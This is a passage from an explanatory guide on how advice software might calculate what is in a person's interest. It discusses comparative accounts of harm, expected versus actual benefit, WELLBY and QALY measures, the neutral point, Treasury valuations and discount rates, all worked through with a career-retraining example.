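Suppose the college also offers a part-time course. The person's life satisfaction would be 5.8 in years 1 to 4, while they study in the evenings, and 6.2 in years 5 to 20. Against the job, this is worth 4 × (−0.2) + 16 × 0.2 = +2.4. The full-time course is worth +3.4 against the job, but only +1.0 against the part-time course. Both figures are correct, so a college that wanted to fill its full-time places could advertise the +3.4 accurately without mentioning the part-time alternative.

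Changing the baseline changes the size of the figures and can change their signs, but it cannot change the order of the options. The interest in the full-time course over the part-time course is 1.0, and the interest in the part-time course over the job is 2.4, so the interest in the full-time course over the job is their sum, 3.4. The part-time figures cancel because they are added once and subtracted once. If a programmer finds that such sums do not match, the program has used different years, weights or probabilities for different pairs of options.

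Northcott builds the same dependence into his definition of harm. He holds that we can't say whether an event harmed someone until we specify what the event and its result are being compared with. Once we do, the answer is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened. Alastair Norcross similarly holds that we can say an act leaves a person worse off than act B would and better off than act C would, but not simply that it harms them. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary claim that an act harms someone, with no comparison specified.

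The ordinary statement usually relies on an unstated baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson 2018) uses a game of darts to show how this can go wrong. You win $1,000 for hitting board 1, $1,200 for hitting the thin ring around it, and $100 for hitting board 2. You can hit either board at will, but not the ring. Suppose that if you had not hit board 1, you would have hit the ring by luck, and that if you had not hit board 2, you would have missed everything. Measured against that baseline, hitting board 1 harms you by $200 and hitting board 2 benefits you by $100. Yet board 1 is clearly the better target, because it pays $1,000 and board 2 pays only $100.

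The mistake is to give each option its own baseline. If one compares the boards with each other, or compares both with not playing, board 1 is ahead by $900. Carlson agrees that a version of the theory with an explicit comparison gets this case right, but he doubts that it can explain why harm matters. He takes up Ben Bradley's objection that almost any act is harmful compared with one alternative and beneficial compared with another, so nobody could obey a rule against harming people. This is a serious problem for a program with the instruction "never act against the user's interests". Recommending the part-time course would break the rule if the alternative is the full-time course, which is better by 1.0, but satisfy it if the alternative is the job, which is worse by 2.4. A program that ranks the options doesn't have this problem. If its designers also want a prohibition, they have to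 choose one baseline for it, such as what the user would do without advice.

Several options can be "in someone's interest" compared with their present job, but only one can be better for them than all the others, unless there is a tie. *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973) makes the same point about governments. If employment, health and defence programmes compete for the same money, every policy within them may be in the public interest compared with its own accepted alternative, but only one of the three programmes can be in the public interest compared with the other two. "In your best interest" should therefore mean "better for you than every other option on the list". An option that isn't the best is not necessarily against your interest. Carlson observes that if it were, you would harm a stranger by giving them $1,000 when you could have given $2,000.

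The list of options should contain only things the person can decide to do. If it included a world without ageing or disease, almost everyone would be badly off by comparison, and a program would rank every real option below that world. The list can include "enrol on the course" but not "finish the course and get a job I love", because part of the second is outside the person's control, just as the ring around board 1 was outside yours.

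An option is in a person's interest if it leaves them better off than the alternative would, though many people compare it with their own past instead. Suppose a person's job brought 6.0 last year but is about to get worse, so that staying would bring 5.5 a year, and another firm offers a job that would bring 5.8. Moving is in their interest by 0.3 a year, although it leaves them below last year's 6.0. Similarly, in Northcott's example, someone who stops a surgeon from curing your blindness has harmed you, even though you are as blind as before. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the before-and-after comparison against such examples, so the meaning of "harm" is still disputed. The dispute doesn't affect a choice between options, because subtracting last year's 6.0 from both jobs still leaves a gap of 0.3.

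### In fact, on the evidence, and in the person's own mind

Now suppose the course is not certain to work. Three in four people like this one finish it and find the new job, for a gain of 3.4. The fourth returns to the old job after two years, for a loss of 2.0. Is enrolling in the person's interest?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes two claims that a self-interest theory makes about such cases. The first is that a person has most reason to do whatever would in fact be best for them. The second is that, when they know only the probabilities, it is rational for them to do whatever has the greatest expected benefit. He calculates this for a gamble with a nine in ten chance of a benefit B and a one in ten chance of losing twice as much, which has an expected benefit of 0.9B − 0.2B = 0.7B. The expected benefit of the course is 0.75 × 3.4 − 0.25 × 2.0 = +2.05.

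Enrolling is therefore in the person's *evidence-relative* interest. If the person would fail, enrolling is against their *fact-relative* interest by 2.0, but the adviser who recommended it made no mistake. If a program gives this advice to 100 such people, about 25 can be expected to end up worse off, so one bad outcome does not show that anything is wrong. If 50 ended up worse off, that would suggest the three-in-four estimate of success was too high.

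The terms come from Parfit's later book *On What Matters*, where he applied them to wrong actions. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates them with someone who takes a sweet from a baby and throws it in the dirt for amusement, not knowing that it contains poison. The act is wrong relative to what the person believes, but it saves the baby's life. Interests can also be belief-relative. A pessimist who puts the chance of success at one in ten would calculate 0.34 − 1.8 = −1.46 and refuse to enrol. The course breaks even at a chance of about 37 per cent, so the refusal follows from the pessimist's belief, and an adviser should try to correct that belief.

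The best option on the evidence can even be one that the person knows is not the best in fact. Suppose there are two full-time courses, A and B. One leads to the new job (+3.4) and the other does not (−2.0), and nobody can tell which is which. Each has an expected value of 0.5 × 3.4 − 0.5 × 2.0 = +0.7. The part-time course is still certain to bring +2.4, so the person should take it, although they can be sure that either A or B would be better. Philosophers usually make the point with a doctor who has one drug that would partly cure a patient and two others, one of which would cure the patient completely and the other kill them, but who cannot tell those two apart. A program should therefore not look for the option most likely to be the best in fact, because here it would pick A or B.

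"On the evidence" also doesn't specify whose evidence. The college may know its drop-out rate when the applicant does not, and the adviser may know something else. The Philosophers' Magazine article raises the deeper worry that it may make no sense to ask what someone ought to do "given only" certain facts. For example, whether a promise binds you depends on whether you made it freely, so the fact that you promised isn't enough to show that you are bound. Similarly, a drop-out rate is a poor guide to the prospects of an applicant who is expecting twins. A program can partly avoid this problem by assigning probabilities to unknown facts instead of leaving them out, but someone still has to supply those probabilities.

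Fact-relative interest has its own problems, even in hindsight, because nobody lives through the option they turned down. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek calls the foundations of judging acts by their actual consequences "highly dubious", and considers evidential probabilities as one way to rescue the idea. A program that gives advice needs the evidence-relative figure anyway, because it is the only one available when the person has to choose.

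Having an interest in something is also different from being interested in it. A toddler has an interest in being vaccinated but isn't interested in it, and an adult may be very interested in online poker that is ruining them. Finlay describes self-interest as having a subjective side, which concerns motivation, and an objective side, which concerns what one does. The formula measures only the objective side. Curiosity and enthusiasm affect the result if they change how well the person's years go, as they probably would on a two-year course.

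### Options that change the date of death

Suppose a patient can have a treatment and live 20 more years at a welfare level of 6.0, or refuse it and live 15 years at 7.0. The treatment lowers welfare by 1.0 a year for the first 15 years, a total loss of 15. For years 16 to 20, the formula has to subtract the patient's welfare without treatment, but without treatment the patient would be dead.

Hanser held that the dead have no level of welfare, not even a neutral one. Their welfare would then be a missing value in a program. Software that skips missing values would compare only the first 15 years, advise against the treatment and never count an early death as a loss. Northcott prefers to give being dead a neutral value. He points out that people say "better off dead", that happy people want to go on living and that some very unhappy people welcome death. These observations suggest a value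 between those of the best and worst lives. Carlson compares the total welfare of the longer and shorter lives, which gives the same result if a neutral year counts as zero.

But the score of a neutral year, d, need not be 0 on a scale of life satisfaction. If some lives that people rate at 1 are worse than no life at all, d must be above 1. The patient's interest in the treatment is then −15 + 5 × (6 − d). If d is 0, the treatment is worth +15. If d is 3, the two options are equal, and if d is 4, the treatment is worth −5. The value of d makes no difference for the training course, because the person is alive in every year of both paths, but it can determine the advice when an option changes the length of a life.

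### Habits that are harmless once

Suppose someone enjoys a few drinks in the evening. Each evening brings 0.001 WELLBYs of pleasure, and the total damage to health grows with the square of the number of evenings, reaching 10 WELLBYs after 5,000 (about five evenings a week for 20 years). The first evening causes only 0.0000004 WELLBYs of damage, less than the pleasure it brings, so it is in the person's interest. All 5,000 together bring 5 WELLBYs of pleasure and 10 of damage, so the habit is against the person's interest.

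The formula's two results are consistent because the baseline changes with each evening. The baseline is a life without drinking for the first evening and a life with 4,999 evenings of drinking for the last, when one more evening does about 0.004 of damage for 0.001 of pleasure. If a program calculated each evening's effect against the evenings before it, the 5,000 answers would add up to −5. Multiplying the first answer by 5,000 gives the wrong total. Rounding causes a similar error, because a program that recorded welfare to one decimal place would enter zero for every evening and conclude that the habit had no effect. Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, makes a related claim about morality, that acts with imperceptible effects matter when they belong to a set of acts that together do perceptible harm.

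A program should therefore compare policies as well as single acts. Parfit's 1984 book gives a case where this matters even though nothing is repeated. A driver whose car has broken down in the desert at midnight offers a stranger a reward, payable on arrival, for a lift home. The driver cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He would therefore not pay once he was home, and the stranger can see this and drives off. Suppose paying the reward would make the driver worse off by 1, and the night in the desert makes him worse off by 5. The act of paying, considered alone, is against his interest by 1, but being a person who keeps promises is in his interest by 4 compared with being a person who never makes a sacrifice. Parfit concludes that, under a self-interest theory, the driver should change his disposition if he can.

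### Benefits and losses that nobody notices

An event or choice can be in a person's interest, or against it, without their knowing. Someone vaccinated in childhood may never know which illness they avoided, and they feel no benefit, but the formula counts the improvement in their health. Northcott adapts an example from Fred Feldman in which someone lives happily in one country and never learns that they would have been happier in another. Staying was against their interest compared with moving.

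The benefit is harder to determine when the two paths feel exactly alike. Suppose a colleague defends the 30-year-old's reputation at a meeting, the 30-year-old never hears of it, and nothing in their career or friendships changes as a result. On views that limit welfare to conscious experience (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "experience requirement"), u is the same on both paths and the benefit is zero. A desire theorist who counts the wish for a good reputation may record a gain in the year of the meeting. The formula works with either value, so the programmer has to decide between them by choosing a theory of welfare.

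## Put welfare on a numerical scale

To compare two welfare paths, a program subtracts one path's welfare from the other's in each year and adds up the differences. The total is meaningful only if the scores measure how much better one year is than another, as well as which is better. In the training-course case, the yearly scores are 5.0, 6.0 and 6.3. If these only ranked the years, 0, 10 and 10.5 would work just as well because they keep the same order. But then the course would lose 10 points in each of the first two years and gain 0.5 in each of the next 18, for a total of −11 instead of +3.4.

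The formula therefore needs a *cardinal* scale, on which equal differences between scores represent equal differences in welfare. A programmer may still multiply every score by the same positive number and add the same constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The multiplication changes all the totals by the same factor, and the constant cancels out in the subtraction.

The constant doesn't cancel if one option gives the person more years of life. For such choices a program also needs a *zero point*, the score of a neutral year (d in the earlier life-extending treatment example).

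Adding up the gains of several people also requires a common unit, just as adding lengths in metres and feet does. Software that advises only one person usually needs one too. If it predicts 6.3 for the new job from the answers of people who have already taken the course, this relies on them using the scale roughly as the applicant will.

### Ratings of moments

One way to put a number on welfare is to ask people how they feel as they go about their day. The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), written for officials who assess policies, describes a phone app called Mappiness that asks users at random times to rate how happy, relaxed and awake they feel. The app also records where they are and what they are doing. By 2021 it had collected more than a million observations from tens of thousands of people.

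A day's score is the average of its ratings, weighted by the time each one covers. Suppose a student on the course spends 8 hours in class, rated 4 out of 10, 2 hours travelling, rated 3, and 6 hours at leisure, rated 7. The average for the 16 waking hours is (32 + 6 + 42) ÷ 16 = 5.0. Ratings collected at random times can be averaged without weighting, because a longer activity is more likely to be interrupted for a rating.

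Nobody has to remember anything, which avoids the errors people make when they look back on an episode. But a happiness scale that starts at "not at all" can't record pain. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks people separately how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and a program that used both answers would need a rule for how much happiness makes up for a point of anxiety.

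### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

The ONS also asks: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Researchers turn the answers into WELLBYs in three steps:

1. Record life satisfaction among people who experience a change and among similar people who don't, or in the same people before and after.
2. Estimate how many points the change itself adds or removes.
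3. Multiply by the number of years the effect lasts and by the number of people affected.

For example, HM Treasury cites an estimate by Clark and colleagues that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, on top of the effect of lost income. A person unemployed for three years would then lose about 1.4 WELLBYs.

The same researchers' European figures provide a rough check on the invented case. Having supportive colleagues is associated with an extra 0.27 points and having varied work with 0.25, so a gain of 0.3 from a better job is plausible. A job that often takes time from family or a partner is associated with a loss of 0.49, which would more than cancel that gain. HM Treasury has less confidence in these job-quality figures than in the one for unemployment, because it is unclear how much of the difference the job causes. People who are already satisfied may get on better with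 their colleagues.

### Health, measured in years people would give up

Health economists use the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which is one year in full health or a longer period in worse health that is valued equally. They usually begin with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The version with five levels for each has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states.

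Each state then needs a value. In a *time trade-off*, people say how much life they would give up to be healthy. *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the general public attribute to different health states?* describes one version. Respondents imagine spending their next ten years in a state such as psychosis, and researchers ask, one year at a time, how many of those years they would give up to live the rest without symptoms. Someone who would give up three years, but no more, values the state at (10 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.7, so ten years in it count as 7 QALYs.

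Other researchers use the patient's own life expectancy instead of ten years. In *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?*, patients compared their health over the previous week with perfect health. A patient who expected to live another 40 years and would give up 4 of them for perfect health would score (40 − 4) ÷ 40 = 0.9.

The method has a zero point because people trade health against length of life, and being dead counts as 0. However, 0 is also the lowest score a health state can get, when someone would give up all ten years to avoid it, so researchers need a different question for states that people consider worse than death. The answers may also reflect impatience. The years given up come at the end, so someone who values later years less will give them up more readily, which makes the health state look worse than it is.

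*Where's WALY?* (Johnson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2016) notes that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, prefers the EQ-5D, but that this measure may not suit services that aim to improve well-being more broadly. In the training course example, the boredom, the lost friends and the better job would not change the student's score of 1 unless the student became anxious or ill.

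### Good years: health plus consumption

*Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* (Cookson, Skarda and colleagues, 2020) extends the QALY to cover living standards, so that economists can compare a health policy with, say, a tax policy and count how many "good years" each group can expect to live. The measure requires data on people's health and consumption (what they spend on living). The economist must also set three parameters by value judgement: a minimal level of consumption, a standard level, and an *elasticity*, which determines how quickly an extra pound loses value as someone grows richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of their next pound if the elasticity is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the elasticity is 2.

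A simple formula with these ingredients, for illustration, is

value of a year = h + (v(c) − v(s)) ÷ (v(s) − v(m)).

Here h is health on the QALY scale, c is the person's consumption, s is standard consumption and m is minimal consumption. The function v turns consumption into value. It is the logarithm of c if the elasticity is 1, and −1/c if the elasticity is 2. A year in full health scores 1 at standard consumption and 0 at minimal consumption.

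Suppose s is £20,000, m is £2,000, and the 30-year-old now consumes £20,000 a year. Their consumption falls to £10,000 a year during the course and rises to £22,000 afterwards, while their health stays the same.

| Elasticity | Each of years 1–2 | Each of years 3–20 | Total, in good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| 1.3 | −0.23 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| 2 | −0.11 | +0.01 | −0.04 |

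HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing public spending, uses the figure of 1.3 to weight gains to richer and poorer households. Cookson and colleagues recommend varying the parameters to see how much the result depends on them. Here, the result changes sign somewhere between 1.3 and 2, so the advice changes even though the course stays the same.

### Matching the measures to theories of welfare

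None of these measures is neutral between the theories of welfare.

| Measure | Theory it fits best | Where they come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary ratings | Hedonism | A happiness rating may leave out pain |
| Life satisfaction (WELLBYs) | Global desire theory | People may be satisfied because they don't know that something they want has failed to happen |
| QALYs | Objective list, but only for health | The weights come from people's preferences, and other goods are missing |
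| Good years | Objective list with two entries | Consumption is a means to welfare, so it stands in for whatever people buy with it |

Life satisfaction is the hardest measure to match to a theory of welfare. It resembles a global desire theory because people judge their lives as a whole by their own standards. But *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* reports a growing literature in which people systematically choose options other than the one they believe would maximise their reported well-being. If so, either they want things besides satisfaction or they choose badly, and a program cannot tell which from a rating alone.

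The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging how well off people are by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be. *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?* (Mitchell, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2017) describes a disagreement between economists who think QALYs already cover capabilities adequately and others who want to measure capabilities directly. A program could use QALYs to choose between two operations without settling this dispute, because the options differ mostly in their effects on health, but it would need a broader measure to choose between two careers.

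### Where zero lies

Suppose a treatment gives someone an extra year of life at a satisfaction level of 6 out of 10. If the zero point (the level at which life is no better than being dead) is 0, the year is worth 6 WELLBYs. If the zero point is 2, the year is worth 6 − 2 = 4. A treatment that raised their satisfaction by one point in each of the next five years would be worth 5 WELLBYs either way, so it would be the better choice only if the zero point is 2.

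Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) explains why the zero point, which the institute calls the neutral point, is hard to place. If it is 5, the middle of the scale, then extending the lives of the many people who answer below 5 would be bad for them. If it is 0, even a life of constant agony could never be bad, because nobody can answer −1. The institute adds that any particular choice between 0 and 5 is arguably ad hoc, whereas 5 is at least principled because, if well-being is life satisfaction, someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied would have zero well-being.

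That principle depends on what people think the numbers mean. The ONS scale runs from "not at all" satisfied to "completely" satisfied, so a person could read 5 as "half satisfied", which sounds better than neutral.

There is little survey evidence. In an unpublished UK survey of only 75 people by Peasgood and colleagues, respondents would choose death over life at about 2 out of 10. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), they found the lower end of the scale difficult to imagine. The Treasury suspected that 2 was too high, because only about 0.01 per cent of people take their own lives and a much larger share answer 2 or below. It assumed a zero point of 1 and called for more research.

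The suicide figures are weak evidence for a lower number. Someone having a year that is worse than nothing may go on living because they expect better years, because they are afraid of dying, or for the sake of their children. Their decision takes into account their whole future and other people's, so it doesn't establish that this year is above the zero point, which concerns only the year's value to them. A program that advises on life-extending treatment should therefore show the result for several zero points and mark where the advice changes.

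Health measures also treat zero differently. A reply in the discussion of *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* notes that QALYs allow states worse than death, while disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the healthy years lost to illness and early death, do not. Anyone who converts one measure into another takes on its convention for zero. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative*, which examines how to compare charities, notes that converting averted DALYs into WELLBYs requires an assumption about the future well-being of the people saved. If zero is set at 2 on the well-being scale, a year at 6 is worth four times as much as a year at 3, though both count as one year saved.

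### What a WELLBY is worth in money

HM Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. This value lets officials compare a gain in life satisfaction with a policy's cost. The value comes from two separate calculations.

The low figure starts from the official value of a QALY, £60,000 in 2014 prices or £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems report an average life satisfaction of about 8, and the Treasury puts the point equal to death at 1. One QALY therefore equals 8 − 1 = 7 points of life satisfaction for a year, and a WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. If the point equal to death is 2, the value Peasgood uses, a WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 6 = £11,693.

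For the high figure, the Treasury used an experiment by Fujiwara in which 282 people made ten choices each. He estimated that life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, rises by 1.25 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income. The Treasury converted this to the 0–10 scale, which has 11 possible answers instead of 7, by multiplying it by 11/7 to get 1.96. At average earnings of £30,673, an extra pound raises life satisfaction by 1.96 ÷ 30,673 points, so raising it by one point for a year costs £30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649. The low and high figures round to £10,000 and £16,000, and their midpoint is £13,000.

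Even converting between scales involves a choice. The Treasury's formula treats each answer as the middle of an equal band, so a 7 on the shorter scale becomes 9.7 instead of 10. Lining up the ends of the scales would make the multiplier 10/6 and lower the high figure to about £14,700.

Before any discounting, the course's gain of 3.4 WELLBYs would be worth £44,200 at the central value and between £34,000 and £54,400 across the range. If the student pays the fees, an adviser should not subtract them from this value, because having less money has presumably already lowered the student's life satisfaction. If an employer or the government pays, it makes sense to compare the value with the fees.

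For changes of more than half a point a year, HM Treasury suggests a second calculation that allows for the falling value of extra money. It values the loss of one point at £20,360 and a gain of 0.3 at £4,344. The course is then worth 18 × £4,344 − 2 × £20,360 = £37,472, compared with £54,400 at the high constant rate. A constant rate can therefore overstate the value of an option with a large early loss and small later gains.

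To update the value, officials multiply it by the growth factor for general prices and by the growth factor for real national income per head raised to the power of 1.3. For example, if prices had risen by 25 per cent and real income per head by 2 per cent, £13,000 would become £13,000 × 1.25 × 1.02^1.3, or about £16,700.

The February 2026 edition of the *Green Book* defines the WELLBY but gives no figure for it, referring readers to the supplementary guidance for the latest one. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she replied that the Treasury had published it in 2021 and that the new *Green Book* reaffirmed the importance of well-being, but she did not commit to updating it. The official value therefore still seems to be the £13,000 from the 2021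 guidance.

In the new edition, HM Treasury also warns that surveys asking what people would pay are often biased or inconsistent, and says officials should use them only when they lack robust evidence from real choices. Both ends of the WELLBY range depend on such surveys, since the value of a QALY comes from one and Fujiwara's experiment is another.

### Does everyone's 6 mean the same?

Two people with equally good lives might answer 6 and 7 because one is more reluctant to give high numbers. The way one person uses the scale can also change over time. The 30-year-old might move from an office where most people dislike their work to one full of enthusiasts, and start to rate the same life half a point lower. A reported 6.3 in the new job would then be equivalent to 6.8 on the old scale, and the course would be better than it looks.

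If some former students rate high and others rate low for reasons unrelated to the course, the errors tend to cancel in an average. They don't cancel if the course itself changes how people use the scale. To check for this, a researcher could ask students to rate the same written description of somebody else's life before and after the course. If a student rates it 6 before and 5.5 after, the researcher can add half a point to the student's later rating of their own life, provided the shift is the same all along the scale.

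*A Happy Probability* (2024) makes a general case for this kind of correction. We think we understand someone who rates their happiness 2 out of 10 instead of 9, and if people do depart from a cardinal scale, researchers could in theory correct the data statistically. That is a reason to keep using surveys, but a correction needs an estimate of the error. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports a pilot survey on whether answers are comparable between people, whether the steps on the scale are equal, and where the neutral point lies. It describes the evidence on all three as scarce.

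### Is the step from 2 to 3 as big as the step from 7 to 8?

On a scale from 0 to 10, going from 2 to 3 may mean escaping misery, while going from 7 to 8 may mean having a nicer holiday. A WELLBY counts both as one point. HM Treasury defends this by citing research by Frijters and Krekel, who suggest that people treat the steps as equal. People may well try to space their answers evenly, since the numbers are evenly spaced, but it is harder to establish whether they succeed.

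A program can at least calculate how unequal the steps would have to be to change its advice. Suppose a point between 5 and 6 is worth k times as much as a point between 6 and 7. Relative to the job, the full-time course then scores 5.4 − 2k and the part-time course scores 3.2 − 0.8k. The full-time course beats the job if k is below 2.7, but it beats the part-time course only if k is below about 1.8. An adviser can therefore be more confident that the person should retrain than that they should do it full-time.

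### Adaptation to disability

Suppose someone rates their life at 7.0, then at 4.0 after losing the use of their legs, and at 6.5 two years later. Their life may have improved because they learned new skills and found work they like. They may instead be using the scale differently, with 6.5 now meaning "good, given my disability". Or they may have stopped wanting what they can no longer have, which is not an improvement under some theories of welfare.

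Asking the person to rate their old life again on the scale as they now use it can help separate these explanations. If they still give it 7.0, most of the recovery looks genuine. If they now give it 9.0, their standards have moved and the gap is 2.5 points instead of 0.5, though they may also remember the old life as better than it was. Neither answer shows whether they have merely given up their former aims.

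The dispute over QALYs is about whose answers to use. Suppose members of the public would give up 4 of 10 years to avoid a disability, while people who have it would give up only 2. The public then values life with the disability at 0.6, and the patients value it at 0.8. Curing the disability for ten years is worth 4 QALYs by the public's values and 2 by the patients'. Extending life with the disability by ten years is worth 6 and 8 QALYs, respectively. Using patients' answers therefore makes curing them look less valuable and extending their lives look more valuable.

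Patients can value a health state from experience, but they may have lowered their expectations, so their answers could hide a real loss. Members of the public may think mainly about the change in health and overlook the rest of the life they would be living if the description doesn't mention satisfaction. *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) asked people to choose between living longer in poor health and dying sooner in full health, and varied what they were told about satisfaction with life or health in these scenarios. People were more likely to choose the longer life when the description included high satisfaction, and the shorter one when it included low satisfaction.

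Ratings don't always return to their earlier level after a bad event. HM Treasury reports that life satisfaction stays lower for as long as unemployment lasts, with no adaptation, and that mental health conditions have a lasting effect. If people just reset the scale to fit their circumstances, unemployed people's ratings should recover too. A program that predicts how people will rate their lives after an injury therefore needs data from people several years after that injury, because neither the first month's ratings nor a general rule about adaptation would predict the later ratings correctly.

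## Set the weight of later years

So far, each weight w(t) in the formula has been 1, so every year counts equally. With these weights, the training course produces 3.4 more WELLBYs than the job over 20 years. Giving later years less weight shrinks that lead, because the course's benefits come later than its drawbacks.

Most calculations set the weights with a single *discount rate*, r, using the rule w(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t. At 3.5 per cent, year 1 has a weight of 0.966, year 2 has 0.934 and year 20 has 0.503. The two years of study therefore reduce the total by 1.90 WELLBYs. The weights of years 3 to 20 add up to 12.31, so the gain of 0.3 a year adds 0.3 × 12.31 = 3.69 WELLBYs, and the course has a net gain of 1.8.

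| Discount rate | Weight of year 20 | Full-time course over job | Part-time course over job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| 1.5% | 0.74 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
| 3.5% | 0.50 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| 7.8% | 0.22 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 12.4% | 0.10 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| 17.8% | 0.04 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The full-time course is the best option at any discount rate below about 7.8 per cent. The part-time course, which has milder drawbacks, is best from there to about 17.8 per cent, and above that keeping the job is best. An adviser who is sure that the right rate is under 7 per cent can recommend the full-time course without choosing an exact rate. Some programs leave the first year undiscounted, which multiplies every total by 1 + r and doesn't change the order of the options.

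### Why the date might not matter

*Temporal neutrality* is the view that the date of a benefit does not in itself affect how much it counts. Sidgwick gave the classic statement in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874): "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He agreed that people may reasonably prefer a certain pleasure now to an uncertain one later, and that a week in ten years' time may matter more than this week if they will be better able to enjoy it. The formula already includes these differences in the probabilities and yearly welfare scores, so they give no reason to change the weights.

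Rawls took the same view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that rational people care equally about all parts of their lives and choose a plan they will not have to blame themselves for later, however things turn out. Someone who turns down the course only because its rewards are distant may well blame themselves at 45.

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain next Wednesday. This seems irrational, because the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is. Someone who believes in temporal neutrality thinks that whether the pain comes this year or next is just as irrelevant. But almost everyone cares more about the near future, and nobody is indifferent to Tuesdays, so the comparison may not convince a person who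 thinks nearness matters.

If that person refuses the course, they will lose 3.4 WELLBYs over their life, but this makes refusing a bad choice only if the unweighted total is the right standard, which is the point in dispute.

Neutrality also seems to conflict with how people feel about the past. In another of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his position would hope for the ten hours, because the pain would be over, while a fully neutral person would hope for the one hour. A program that gives advice can ignore this disagreement, because the past is the same whichever option the person chooses and so cancels out when the program subtracts one path from the other.

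### Neutral about time, partial about people

Sidgwick noticed that if I can ask why I should give up a pleasure for somebody else's sake, I can also ask why I should give up a pleasure today for the sake of myself in 20 years. Parfit later used this parallel to attack the self-interest theory, whose supporters think only the first question is reasonable.

| View | Whose welfare counts | Which times count |
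|---|---|---|
| Impartial morality | Everyone's, equally | All times, equally |
| Self-interest theory | Only the person's own | All times, equally |
| Present-aim theory | Whatever the person now cares about | Whatever the person now cares about |

According to the present-aim theory, people have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present aims. Suppose the 30-year-old understands the figures but cares little about how life will go after 40. A self-interest theorist would call it irrational to refuse the course for that reason, but a present-aim theorist need not. In the simplest of the several versions Parfit described, any present desire counts. In the *critical* version, some desires are irrational in themselves, so the man who ignores Tuesdays would still be making a mistake. A defender of this version could say the same of someone who ignores their own old age.

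Parfit argued that the self-interest theorist is open to attack from two sides. A present-aim theorist can ask why reasons can depend on who someone is but not on when they are acting. A moralist can ask why reasons should depend on who someone is at all, if they don't depend on the time.

The best-known reply, which David Brink makes in *Rational Egoism and the Separateness of Persons* (1997), is that a person who gives something up for their own future is compensated later, whereas a person who gives something up for a stranger may get nothing back. The two sacrifices do differ in this way, since the 30-year-old who endures the course is the one who enjoys the new job. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that to see oneself as a person who lasts through time is to see all stages of one's life as equally real, so a reason one will have later is already a reason now.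 But Nagel used a similar argument to defend altruism, so a self-interest theorist who relies on this one may have to accept altruistic reasons too.

Even if Parfit is right, the course is still better for the person's life as a whole by 3.4 WELLBYs. Someone who knows this and acts on other aims may not be irrational, but a program can report the figure without settling that question.

### Caring less about a distant self

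The reply from compensation assumes that being the same person as one's later self matters a great deal. Parfit denied this. He held that psychological links matter instead, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character. These links come in degrees, and most people have more of them with themselves next year than with themselves in 40 years. He therefore thought it could be rational to care less about one's later self when the links are weaker. Jeff McMahan developed a similar idea, which he called "time-relative interests", in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002).

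This kind of discounting depends on how strongly a person's earlier and later selves are linked, not on how much time has passed. If someone's character hardly changes between 30 and 50, the later years should be discounted very little. A religious conversion could weaken the links more in a month than ordinary life does in a decade. Suppose the two years of study count fully and every later year counts for a fraction c because retraining changes the person. The total is then 5.4c − 2.0, so the course is still in the person's interest unless c is below 0.37. People who retrain surely keep more than that fraction of the links to their earlier selves.

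There are several replies to Parfit:

- Brink distinguishes direct links from *continuity*, which is a chain of overlapping links. A woman of 70 may remember nothing of being 10, but if she remembers being 40, and at 40 remembered being 10, the chain is unbroken. If continuity is what matters, distance in time doesn't weaken it.
- The discount depends on when someone makes the calculation. At 30, the person's life at 50 gets a low weight, and at 50 it gets the full weight. If "the person's interest" means the interest of one person with one life, it shouldn't depend on the date of the calculation.
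- A future year is no less good or bad for the person who lives through it because an earlier self feels distant from it.

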